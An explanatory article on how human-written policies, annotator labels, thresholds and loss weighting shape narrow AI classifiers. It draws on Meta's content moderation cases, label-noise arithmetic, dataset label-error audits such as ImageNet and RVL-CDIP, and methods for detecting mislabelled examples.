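# How human-supplied labels and policies shape the behaviour of narrow AI systems

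## What narrow AI systems are and what people supply to them

A narrow AI system is built for one task or a small fixed set of tasks, such as filtering spam, reading number plates or steering a car. Some follow instructions that programmers wrote by hand, some use a model fitted to data, and many combine the two. People usually contrast narrow AI with general intelligence, the ability to handle new kinds of tasks and situations without further help from the system's builders.

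In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) observed that narrow, special-purpose systems sometimes outperform people at well-described tasks, but cannot take on a new task without a great deal of work by human researchers. One of his examples is a program that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. This is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories. After training on many photographs that people have labelled "cat" or "dog", it can classify new photographs of cats and dogs. Given a photograph of a horse, it can still only answer "cat" or "dog", because those are the categories its makers gave it.

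Chollet also argued that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a single task by building in what they already know or by supplying enough training data. Much of that knowledge and data consists of human judgment, and one ordinary automated decision shows how many people contribute to it.

### From an uploaded video to its removal

In the second week of November 2023, someone posted a video on Instagram that seemed to show the aftermath of a strike at or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. People, including children, lay injured or lifeless on the ground, and a caption in Arabic and English condemned the attack. Software at Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, removed the post and then rejected the user's appeal. The Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, gave an unusually full account of how this happened in its December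 2023 decision, *Al-Shifa Hospital*. When it announced the ruling, the Board noted that the removal and the rejection were both based on a classifier's score and that no person reviewed either one.

People had still made choices at every step, starting with the categories. A policy is a written statement of what is allowed or what should be done, and Meta's staff had written one on violent and graphic content. It banned videos of people or dead bodies outside medical settings if they showed "visible internal organs". It allowed images of violent death if they were behind a warning screen and only adults could see them. Meta's staff had therefore decided, long before anyone filmed this video, that visible organs would lead to removal and a fatal head wound to a warning.

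Some checks on an upload need no model. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists rate limits, which cap how quickly an account can post, and matching technology, which compares an upload with a reference list of items that Meta has already judged. A rate limit is a rule, an instruction of the form "if these conditions hold, do this" that software executes. People chose the number in the rate limit and the entries on the reference lists. During the Gaza war, Meta's specialist teams were adding videos to these lists, and copies of those videos were then removed automatically.

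The classifier learns from earlier human decisions to estimate how likely a post is to break a particular policy. When Meta's reviewers find a violation, they mark which policy the post breaks, and Meta trains its models on those marks. Each mark is a label, the answer that a model learns to reproduce for an example. Labels can come from people or from records. A person who supplies labels is an annotator, so Meta's reviewers are annotators, though most of them would probably describe their job as deciding what stays up. People also influence which examples the model learns from. Meta (2022) describes a system that helps to pick training data that "reflects our goals", meaning the company's goals.

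According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), the model's prediction goes to a separate enforcement system, which determines whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a review team. People set that system's threshold, the score above which the model's output triggers an action. After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the thresholds for removing graphic content from Israel and Gaza. It wanted to catch more of the violent material then spreading widely on its platforms, but the change also made it more likely to remove posts that broke no policy. Meta had not restored the earlier thresholds by 11 December.

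Meta's staff had also decided which actions were available. When the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta said that it could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, but that even if it did, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had shared it to raise awareness. The rule about organs did not include that option, though, and Meta told its reviewers to follow such rules to the letter. As far as the Board could tell, the automated systems also had no setting for adding a screen when a post was shared to condemn or raise awareness, so removal was in effect the default.

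Another rule rejected appeals when the classifier was highly confident, which prevented those cases from being referred to a person. The Oversight Board could not establish whether the classifiers were able to send such a post to human reviewers at all, though Meta had built such a route elsewhere. The Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* recounts how a nudity classifier removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms, which had the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the picture. Meta then improved how Instagram detects such contextual signals. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send to human reviewers an extra 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

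In the Al-Shifa case, people looked at the video only after the Board selected it. Meta restored the post with a warning screen and added a copy of the video to a matching list so that identical uploads would get the same treatment.

Meta counted 23.8 million removals of ordinary user content on Facebook in the European Union in the first half of 2025, and automation carried out 19.3 million of them, or 81%. The automated share was 99% for spam but only 11% for violence and incitement, where the decision often depends on what the writer meant. These percentages cover only the final step, the removal itself. People wrote the policy, labelled the examples and set the threshold beforehand.

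### How training on labels works

Suppose a company wants a classifier for threats. It collects posts, and annotators label each one 1 for "threat" or 0 for "no threat". The model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values inside it. It takes in a post and returns a score, p, between 0 and 1. Training means adjusting the values so as to reduce a loss, a quantity that grows as the scores disagree with the labels. For two categories a common choice is

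loss = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

where y is the label and log is the natural logarithm. If the annotator wrote 1 and the model returned 0.9, the loss on that post is about 0.11. Had the model returned 0.1, the loss would be 2.3. The training software averages the loss over a batch of examples, shifts the internal values slightly in the direction that lowers it, and does this again and again until the average stops falling.

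Annotators often disagree about whether a post is a threat. For posts the model cannot tell apart, the average loss is lowest when the model's score equals the share labelled as threats. Suppose there are ten such posts and annotators labelled seven of them as threats. If the model gives each post a score of p, the average loss is −[0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p)]. This is 0.69 at a score of 0.5, 0.76 at 0.9, and 0.61 at 0.7, which is the minimum. Given enough data, the fitted function therefore estimates how likely an annotator would be to give each label. It is only an estimate because the training data do not contain ten interchangeable copies of every post, so the model has to extrapolate from similar ones.

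This calculation uses the labels and includes no separate record of whether a post really was a threat. The model is therefore fitted to the truth only as far as the labels are correct.

The labels people supply can be far from the right answer. The Oversight Board's *United States posts discussing abortion* (2023) concerns three posts in which the writers mocked their opponents' views. One described lawmakers who had proposed the death penalty for abortion as "so pro-life we'll kill you dead if you get an abortion". A classifier for hostile speech sent all three posts to human reviewers, and six of the seven reviewers found a death threat. Meta and the Board later agreed that none of the posts contained one, and the Board did not think any of them ambiguous. A model trained only on those seven verdicts, and unable to tell the three posts apart, would minimise its loss by giving each post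 a score of 6/7, or about 0.86, when the right answer is 0. This model is hypothetical, but Meta does train on its reviewers' decisions, and the Board warned that models trained on present-day moderation data will repeat the mistakes and biases in that data.

People also choose the loss. An engineer who worries more about missed threats than about false alarms can make an error on a post labelled "threat" count five times as much as an error on any other post. A post that three annotators in ten would call a threat then gets a score of about 0.68 instead of 0.30, even though no label has changed. Anyone who reads the score as a probability will be misled unless they know about the weighting.

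Human labels are used to evaluate narrow AI systems as well as to train them. Before Meta fully launches a new automated tool, it runs the tool without letting it act, logs what it would have done, and has reviewers judge the results. A change in how people label can therefore be mistaken for a change in what they are labelling. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) recorded more nudity and graphic violence on both Facebook and Instagram, and attributed the increase largely to changes in reviewer training and workflow that affected how people labelled the samples.

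Careful labels are also slow to produce. PPC Land's *Meta's secret weapon against content chaos* reports that expert reviewers train for about two months and then produce several hundred labels a week, so a few thousand good labels take months. This gives companies a reason to reuse the decisions their ordinary reviewers already make, even though those decisions include errors.

### One requirement in three forms

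Labels are judgments about examples, rules are instructions in code, and policies are instructions in prose. The requirement "no threats" can take any of these forms, and it works differently in each.

Labels give a model judged cases without the reasons for the judgments. "I know which bus you take, and on Friday I'll be on it with a knife" is labelled "threat". "I will kill you for sending me spoilers!", which the Oversight Board cites as a classic false alarm, is labelled "no threat". Meta does not require its front-line reviewers to record their reasons, and when the Board looked into the abortion posts, the company had no further information on why six people had decided wrongly. A model trained on such labels has to infer what the threats have in common, and it may learn a pattern the annotators didn't have in mind.

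A programmer might write the same requirement as a rule:

```
if "kill you" in post_text:
    send_to_reviewer(post)
```

Anyone who reads code can predict what this will do. It flags all three abortion posts, since each contains the words "kill you", and the joke about spoilers. It does not flag the message about the bus and the knife.

In 2023, Meta's policy prohibited "threats that could lead to death". Threats included "statements of intent to commit violence", statements advocating violence, and "aspirational or conditional statements to commit violence". Meta said it tries to use language and context to distinguish casual remarks from credible threats. A policy written this way can apply to cases it doesn't list, but only if whoever applies it can supply what the text leaves out. One case in the Oversight Board's *Rhetorical Threats Against Authorities* (2026) concerns an Instagram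 user who wrote in Italian that people who still revere Mussolini should go to Piazzale Loreto. A reader has to know that Mussolini's corpse was publicly displayed there in 1945 to see how the comment could be a threat. Meta removed the comment, then restored it after deciding that the reference was a threat signal but the comment posed no imminent risk.

On a working platform these forms depend on one another. The policy tells annotators how to label, the labels train the classifier, and rules turn its scores into actions. But they change at different speeds. Reviewers can start applying a new sentence of policy as soon as they have read it, while a classifier trained on old decisions keeps reproducing them until someone retrains it on new ones. For this reason, Meta calls the training of both its technology and its review teams gradual.

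Large language models can take a policy as text, which may shorten the delay. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announced a phased move to more advanced AI systems, each of which must first outperform the existing methods in testing. Meta's staff still write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the highest-stakes decisions. When a company uses a general-purpose model only for content enforcement, the model is part of a narrow system.

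### Moving the threshold

A false positive is a case that the system wrongly flags as belonging to the target category. The opposite error is a missed case, or false negative. With a fixed model, people trade one error against the other by moving the threshold. The table shows the results of applying three thresholds to eight invented posts with fixed scores.

| Post | Really a threat? | Score | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.50 |
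|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a victim, a time and a weapon | yes | 0.97 | removed | removed | removed |
| Promises to break a colleague's legs | yes | 0.91 | removed | removed | removed |
| Mocks a law in the voice of its supporters | no | 0.86 | left up | **false positive** | **false positive** |
| Threatens a neighbour "if you park here again" | yes | 0.78 | **missed** | removed | removed |
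| Jokes about killing a friend over spoilers | no | 0.64 | left up | left up | **false positive** |
| Threatens a witness in local slang | yes | 0.55 | **missed** | **missed** | removed |
| Reports on a murder trial | no | 0.31 | left up | left up | left up |
| Shares a recipe | no | 0.08 | left up | left up | left up |
| Total errors | | | 0 false positives, 2 missed | 1 false positive, 1 missed | 2 false positives, 0 missed |

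No threshold gets all eight right, because the model ranks the mockery of a law above two real threats. Only a better model or better labels could fix that. Each of the three settings makes two errors, so the number of errors doesn't show which is best. The choice depends on how much worse it is to leave up a threat against a witness than to delete a joke, which is a value judgment that cannot be derived from the training data.

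Meta has moved its thresholds in both directions. It lowered them for the Gaza war, and in January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down. He called this a tradeoff and said "we're going to catch less bad stuff". Meta had estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from between 0.06% and 0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes and partly to users sharing more of this content. Both changes are in the direction expected from the table, but it is harder to tell how much of them the thresholds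 caused, because Meta had also switched off some of its worst-performing systems, given other classifiers extra signals and added layers of review.

Estimates of how many false positives remain depend on the measure. Meta mainly uses precision, the share of removals that were correct. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. The European report for early 2025 gives a lower figure, with Meta reversing only 4.1% of automated actions across the two platforms. The two figures cover different periods, regions and kinds of action, but precision is the better measure because the reversal rate leaves out wrongful removals that are never reversed. Neither figure counts missed violations, so a platform could reach 100% precision by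 removing only the most obvious ones.

### Systems that need no labelled examples

Some narrow systems learn without any labels from people. AlphaZero, a program that Google's DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It began with random moves and studied no human games. When a game ended, the program recorded +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, and trained its network to predict that result from the positions along the way. It also trained the network to prefer the moves that its look-ahead search had favoured.

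Its makers still had to supply the rules of each game, which set the legal moves and when play ends, and they had to define winning. That definition guides training much as labels do in other systems. If the programmers had declared the checkmated side the winner, the same training procedure would have produced a player that tries to get its own king checkmated.

Self-play works for chess because a program can use the rules to determine the correct result of every finished game, with very little computation and as many times as the developers like. In content moderation, programmers can't write a procedure that settles whether a post was a threat, so people have to make that judgment, and they are sometimes wrong.

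## Wrong labels: when errors cancel out and when they are learned

Annotators click the wrong button, misread their instructions and sometimes share a misunderstanding. The harm to a trained model depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. A random label error, such as a misclick, is equally likely for any example. A systematic label error recurs for the same kind of example, so a model can learn it as a pattern. For instance, if no annotator knows a local slang, they may label every threat written in it "no threat".

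### The arithmetic of flipped labels

Take a platform with a single policy, and let p be the chance that a post of a given kind violates it. A moderator who wants to make as few mistakes as possible removes such posts when p is above one half and leaves them up when it is below. Now suppose that every label has the same chance, e, of flipping to its opposite. A post then carries the label "violation" either because it is one and its label did not flip, or because it is not one and its label did. Adding the two probabilities gives the apparent chance of a violation:

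apparent chance = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With enough data, a model trained on these labels returns the apparent chance as its score. If e is 0.2, a true chance of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and a true chance of 0.1 becomes 0.26, so the flips pull scores towards one half. But a true chance of one half stays the same whatever e is, and as long as e is below one half, a higher true chance always gives a higher apparent one. The apparent chance is therefore above one half exactly when the true chance is. Even with one label in five wrong, the ideal decision for each post is the same as it would be with correct labels.

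This works only for a threshold of one half. If e is 0.2, the apparent chance never exceeds 0.8, so a platform that removes only posts scoring above 0.9 would remove nothing. Its engineers could restore the intended behaviour by lowering the threshold to 0.74, but they would first need to know e.

If annotators instead never flag an acceptable post but miss violations at a rate r, the apparent chance is (1 − r)p. With r at 0.3, it reaches one half only when the true chance is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, so the model wrongly lets through posts whose true chance is between 0.5 and 0.71. The table compares the two cases, with scores on the wrong side of one half in bold.

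| True chance of a violation | Score if every label flips with probability 0.2 | Score if annotators miss 30% of violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 0.65 | 0.59 | **0.46** |
| 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

If annotators miss at least half of all violations, the score never rises above one half and the model lets every post through. The scores still rank the posts correctly, so a lower threshold would correct the decisions.

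No threshold helps with the threats in local slang. If annotators always label them harmless, their chance of being a violation appears to be 0 when it is actually 1, and the model cannot learn to rank them above posts that really are harmless. Collecting more labels from the same annotators only makes the model more confident in the mistake.

Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, similarly distinguish errors that depend on neither the example's true category nor its features, errors that depend only on the category, and errors that depend on both. They put annotators' random slips in the first group and think these are probably easy to fix. Examples that people find hard to classify produce errors that depend on the features, which seem harder to fix.

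### What limited data and memorisation change

The derivation assumes that the model sees enough labels for each kind of post for the errors to average out. Random errors increase the number of labels needed because they bring the apparent chance closer to one half. For borderline posts, the number needed to tell which side they fall on grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², so it is about 2.8 times as high at e = 0.2, and 25 times as high at e = 0.4, as it is with no errors.

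A model with many internal values can also memorise individual examples, including their wrong labels. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers until they reproduced 99–100% of the wrong labels in their training data. In some runs, the researchers had made about 60% of the labels wrong at random. This greatly reduced the classifiers' accuracy, although an ideal classifier would have lost none because the correct label was still much more common than any single wrong one. When the researchers deleted the examples that their detection method flagged and trained again, test accuracy in these runs rose by 28 to 47 percentage points. Deleting the same number of examples at random changed accuracy by less than two points in any setting, so the gain came from removing wrong labels, not from training on less data.

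However, the models had memorised few of the wrong labels after two passes through the data, and their test accuracy peaked well before the fortieth and last pass. Stopping training early therefore avoids some of the damage, provided that the engineers have reliable test labels for deciding when to stop.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on the type of model. In *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, Karr and Ruane (2026) trained several classifiers to assign short DNA fragments to one of three viruses. They changed the labels of a random share of the 5,869 training fragments, from none up to 95%, then retrained each classifier and ran it on 6,000 new fragments. A decision tree, which sorts examples through a series of yes-or-no splits, assigned nearly the same number of fragments to each virus at every error level. A random forest, which combines many such trees,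 began to diverge when about 75% of the labels were wrong. A small neural network became erratic much sooner. It stopped predicting one of the viruses and swung twice between the other two.

The random forest tolerated about as many wrong labels as one could expect. If a wrong label is equally likely to name either of the other two viruses, the correct label remains the most common until two thirds of the labels are wrong. The decision tree's steadiness doesn't necessarily mean it classified the fragments correctly, since a classifier can assign the right number of fragments to each virus and still mix up which fragments they are. The neural network had only one unit in each hidden layer and ran on default settings, so we can infer little about modern networks from its behaviour. Karr and Ruane ran this experiment only once, but it does show that the share of random errors isn't enough to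 predict what a particular classifier will do.

### How many labels are wrong

For years researchers mostly treated the labels in standard test sets as correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten of the most commonly used sets, covering images, text and sound. Software first flagged labels that a trained model's predictions contradicted. Five paid online workers then reviewed each flagged label, except in the two largest sets, where they reviewed a random sample. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels reviewed were wrong by this standard.

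The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3%. It ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million sketches. In ImageNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or nearly 6%.

These are lower bounds because they leave out any errors that the software did not flag. For ImageNet, the researchers therefore had experts examine 1,000 unflagged images, and the experts found something wrong with 16% of the labels. That raised the estimate for ImageNet as a whole to about 20%. However, only about 3% of the 1,000 images had an alternative label that was clearly better. For 9%, the experts thought that both the given label and an alternative fitted the picture, and for nearly 4% they thought neither did. Much of the problem came from requiring a single label for a photograph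 with several things in it.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a larger audit of RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages that became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Researchers use the collection to test software that sorts documents into 16 types, but its makers never published definitions of the types. Seven undergraduate volunteers spent about two years checking every label by hand against newly written criteria, and the project lead reviewed every label they rejected or were unsure about.

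About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. No category fitted 5.2% of all pages, a different category was right for 3.8%, and 1.5% belonged to two categories. The error rate was 1.5% for résumés but 31% for pages labelled "letter". The reviewers found a better category for 3,878 of the supposed letters, and 3,253 of those were memos. They judged only 92 pages labelled "memo" to be letters. Random slips between two categories of equal size would have produced similar numbers in both directions.

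The audit's error count is uncertain. Larson and Leach say the boundary between letters and memos is often unclear, and they based their criteria on what each category mostly contained. Someone with a different definition of a letter would count a different number of errors. On a sample of 1,500 documents, agreement among the reviewers was substantial, at 0.74 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

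One mistake, unrelated to definitions, is the labelling of placeholder pages that read "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE" as advertisements. Of 494 pages containing the phrase "image not available", 375 carry the label "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one classified all 54 such pages in the test set as advertisements. Eleven of those pages had other labels, so the systematic error spread to cases where the original annotators hadn't made it.

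### When the test labels are wrong

If 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 95%, because the scoring program counts its correct answers on those examples as mistakes. In a two-category task with random errors, the formula for flipped labels applies again, and a classifier with true accuracy a scores e + (1 − 2e)a. With e at 0.05, a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% scores 86%. The more accurate of two classifiers still scores higher.

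Systematic labelling errors in a test set can reverse the ranking of classifiers. A classifier that has learned the annotators' mistakes is marked correct for repeating them, so it could score 100% on a test where a perfect classifier would score 95%. Northcutt and colleagues tested 34 published ImageNet models for this effect, using only the images for which their workers had agreed on a label different from the original. On the original labels, the large network NASNet ranked first and the much smaller ResNet-18 ranked last. On the corrected labels, NASNet fell to 29th and ResNet-18 rose to first.

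On the full test set the ranking hardly changed, because only about 3% of the images had been corrected. The researchers calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if that share rose to about 9%, which they thought many companies' own data could reach. They suggested that large models fit fine patterns in the data, including the annotators' habits, but did not test this against other explanations. The selection of images may also have contributed, because the researchers found the errors by looking for disagreement with a ResNet-50. That model itself climbed from 20th to 2nd, so the selection may favour models that resemble it.

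Simple arithmetic shows the effect in RVL-CDIP. The highest published score is 98.8%, so the model's predictions differed from the labels on about 480 of the 40,000 test pages. The audit found label errors on 4,317 of those pages. Even if all 480 differences fell on wrong labels, the model must have reproduced at least 3,837 of them, or 89%. Near-copies in the training data, which exist for about 35% of the test pages, made this easier.

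The collection's own test pages also understated the harm from the wrong labels. When Larson and Leach retrained models on the corrected labels, seven models that read only the page image and LayoutLMv3, which reads both image and text, gained at most 4 percentage points on those pages. On 1,002 pages from other sources, the image models gained between 10 and 16 points, and LayoutLMv3 went from 84% to 97%. Nearly all of LayoutLMv3's improvement was on handwritten pages. Versions trained on the original labels had recognised between 16% and 31% of these, compared with 93% after correction. The reviewers had moved about 1,800 handwritten pages out of other categories, which probably explains much of the change.

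### Error and disagreement

Some differences between annotators are not errors. The ImageNet experts spent over a minute on each picture and still disagreed about 23% of them until they discussed them. For a question such as whether a post is hateful, there may be no answer that everyone would accept even after discussion.

People usually settle such differences by asking several annotators and taking a majority vote, which works well against random errors. If five annotators are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. Real annotators' mistakes are not independent, so the gain is usually smaller. Li and colleagues used one set of human labels for small photographs in which a single annotator's labels were wrong 17% of the time and the combined labels were wrong 9% of the time.

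A majority vote doesn't correct a mistake that most annotators share. Six of the seven reviewers of the abortion posts made the same mistake, and more reviewers with the same training would probably have made it too. A vote can also discard the right answer. If only one annotator in five understands a comment because they know what happened to Mussolini's corpse in Piazzale Loreto, the other four outvote them.

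Voting also discards how divided the annotators were. If three of five call a post a threat, the resulting label is "threat", just as it would be if all five had. Suppose annotators split this way on every post in a large group of similar posts. A model trained on the individual labels would score these posts at about 0.6, and a platform could use that score to refer them to a person. A model trained on the majority labels would score them close to 1, and the platform might remove them automatically.

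Whether disagreement among annotators is worth keeping depends on what the labels are for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways of instructing annotators. Descriptive instructions ask annotators for their own views, so the dataset serves as a detailed survey of what they believe. Prescriptive instructions ask them to apply one belief, set out in written guidelines, so that a model can apply it to new cases. They urge dataset makers to choose one approach deliberately and document the choice.

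The same split between annotators means different things under the two approaches. If a company asked five people whether a joke offended them and two said yes, all five labels may be correct. If it instead asked whether the joke broke a written rule and got the same split, either someone misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear. A content moderation policy is prescriptive, so Meta can treat a reviewer's verdict as wrong even when the reviewer sincerely believed it. Without a record of the instructions, someone who later finds the two dissenting labels can't tell whether to correct or keep them.

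*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators normally don't record which written guidelines they relied on for each example, and proposes storing those guidelines alongside the label. If a team then discovered that its annotators had misread one guideline, it could pull up every label that depended on it instead of searching the whole dataset.

### How software finds wrong labels

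Checking hundreds of thousands of labels by hand is slow, so most methods look for labels that contradict a model's predictions. A model that has memorised its training data is no use for this, because its predictions match the wrong labels too. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) builds on earlier techniques and avoids this problem by comparing each label with the prediction of a model that was not trained on that example.

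Suppose the task is to find memos that carry the label "letter". The software divides the pages into, say, four parts, trains a model on three of them and uses it to predict the fourth, and repeats this until every page has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. It then averages the probability that the models gave to "memo" across all the pages labelled "memo". That average, say 0.8, becomes the threshold for the category. If a page labelled "letter" has a probability of 0.85 for "memo", it exceeds the threshold, and the software counts it as a probable memo. If a page exceeds the thresholds for several categories, the software chooses the most probable one. Each category has its own threshold because models tend to give higher probabilities for some categories than for others.

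Counting the pages this way gives an estimate of how often each category is mistaken for each of the others. The method assumes that the chance of each mistake depends only on the true category. A leopard may be more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but every leopard must be equally likely to be labelled "jaguar". That assumption fails when annotators mislabel one kind of leopard and get the rest right.

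Confident learning can help people decide which labels to check. In ImageNet, experts found problems with 41% of the labels it flagged and 16% of those it did not. However, the labels it flags can differ from those a person would doubt. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found a mismatch between the errors the method produced and those people recognised.

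Detectors can also wrongly flag correct labels in rare categories, because models tend to be less confident about those categories and detectors treat low confidence as a sign of error. Chibane and colleagues show this with an artificial dataset in which one category makes up 10% of the examples and each category contains five wrong labels. The ten examples that an ordinary detector ranked as most likely to be mislabelled all came from the small category. After the researchers calibrated the model, adjusting its confidence to match how often it is right, the detector flagged examples from both categories. In tests on 19 datasets of text and tables, calibration also improved the classifiers they trained after filtering out suspect labels. Without calibration, a company that cleans its data automatically could delete many of its few correct examples of a rare violation.

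Another group of methods measures how strongly each example affects the model during training. An example with an unusual label has a large effect on the model's prediction for that same example, called self-influence, because nothing else in the data supports the label. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) found that self-influence detected errors well when they were spread evenly over all categories, but did much worse when only one category contained errors. Part of the drop may be because there were fewer errors to find, since the measure also did worse when the researchers lowered the overall error rate.

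In November 2026, Li and colleagues introduced a method for finding wrong labels that a trained model has already memorised. For each example, the method calculates how further training would adjust the model's internal values to fit the label better. Memorisation makes these adjustments tiny, but their pattern across the model remains. The method compares this pattern with the average pattern for each category, tries the most similar other category as the label, and flags the example if the new label fits better. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog", for example, tends to fit better with the label "cat".

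On two sets of human labels with error rates of about 40%, this method found between 31% and 72% of the wrong labels, depending on the model and dataset, and at least 94% of the labels it flagged were wrong. It checked 5,000 images in 14 seconds, whereas confident learning needed four further rounds of training and about 23 minutes. Confident learning estimated the total number of errors more accurately but flagged more correct labels as wrong.

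Errors between similar categories remained the hardest to find. In photographs from 100 categories, the method of Li and colleagues found 54% of the human errors that confused categories from different groups, such as an animal with a vehicle, but only 28% of those within a group. In a test with 1,000 species, it found 97% of the labels that the researchers had switched to a random species and 49% of those switched to a related one. People confuse similar things most often, so tests with random switches overstate how well detectors would find ordinary human mistakes.

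RVL-CDIP is a harder test because its errors follow conventions used throughout the collection. Larson and Leach applied confident learning to the test pages with eleven different models and compared the results with their reviewers' verdicts. The reviewers had judged 11.8% of the labels wrong or doubtful, while the method estimated between 2% and 6%. It found less than a quarter of the bad labels overall, and 12% of those on pages labelled as letters. It found the fewest with LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the eleven models on the original test, apparently because that model had learned the faulty convention best.

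Held-out predictions do not help here. If people label most memos with a letterhead as letters, they do so in all four parts of the data. The model that judges the fourth part has learned the same error from the other three, so it predicts the wrong label with high confidence. The method detects an isolated error because similar examples are labelled correctly, which is not the case when the error is shared.

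More computing power or a better detector cannot fully solve this. Two collections could have identical pages and labels even if a memo with a letterhead really counts as a letter in one, while in the other it doesn't but every annotator thought it did. No method that looks only at pages and labels can tell these collections apart. Doing so takes information from outside the dataset, such as an expert's judgment or a written definition. Larson and Leach could say that 3,253 documents labelled as letters were memos only after they had written down what a letter and a memo are.

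## Labels that answer a different question from the one that matters

The wrong labels in RVL-CDIP were wrong answers to the question its annotators faced, such as whether a page is a letter. A system can also go wrong when every label is right, if developers use the labels to answer a different question. They may treat an annotator's correct report that a skirt in a photograph is short as a verdict that someone broke a dress code, or a hospital's correct record that a patient's care cost $5,000 last year as a measure of how ill the patient was. Searching the labels for mistakes doesn't help in these cases.

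### Facts in place of judgments

Many rules depend on facts. If a forum bans obscene language, a company could seemingly ask annotators which comments contain it, train a model on their answers and have software apply the ban. This also saves money, since a dataset made to describe photographs or comments can be reused for many rules. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this method gives the same results as asking people directly whether an item breaks the rule.

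They invented four codes, each with three prohibited features.

| Code | An item breaks the code if it has any of these features |
|---|---|
| Clothing for an office or school | high skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | high sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in an apartment building | large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
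| Comments on a forum | negative remarks about race, religion, gender or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

The researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments for each code and recruited 3,373 online workers in the United States and Canada. One group reported whether each of the three features was present, without knowing about the code. Software then applied the rule, recording a violation whenever a worker had reported at least one feature. Another group read the code, decided whether each item broke it, and then marked the features that justified the decision. In each condition, twenty workers labelled each item, giving 40,000 verdicts per code.

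The software recorded more violations than the people who judged directly, although the two procedures should logically agree. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The verdicts differed significantly for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals, rising to 63% for meals with at least 20% disagreement about their features. The shares for meals would be lower among ordinary lunches, because the researchers had picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present.

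People who read the code may have judged differently from those who only reported features because they knew more about the setting. An outfit might show a lot of skin for an office but not for a night out. The researchers had a third group report features after learning the context, for example that the clothes were for "an office or school setting". Their answers still differed significantly from the direct judgments for all four codes. The context made no significant difference to the feature reports for meals and dogs, and for comments it increased the share of items with significantly different verdicts from about 4% to 10%. Checks on part of the data also found no significant difference between having workers judge violation or compliance, or between having them give their verdict before or after assessing the features.

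Some of the gap could arise because any one of three features triggers a violation. Suppose workers wrongly report an absent feature 5% of the time. The software would then record a violation for 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of the items that have none of the features, while a worker answering a single question with the same error rate would do so for 5%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because for 11 of the 12 features, workers who were judging violations also reported the feature itself less often. They were less willing to call a skirt short, for example, when that meant somebody had broken a rule.

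The difference carried over to trained models. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items, taking the direct judgments as the correct answers. For all four codes, the models trained on feature reports were less accurate and produced more false positives. Accuracy fell about as much as it did from adding 20 to 40% label noise or removing 50 to 95% of the data. For comments, replacing a small language model with a larger one raised accuracy by 2.1%, whereas training the small model on direct judgments raised it by 5.5%, though results for comments varied a lot between training runs. The comparison with noise applies only to the size of the loss, because these labels lean towards "violation" rather than erring at random, and collecting more of them would not correct this.

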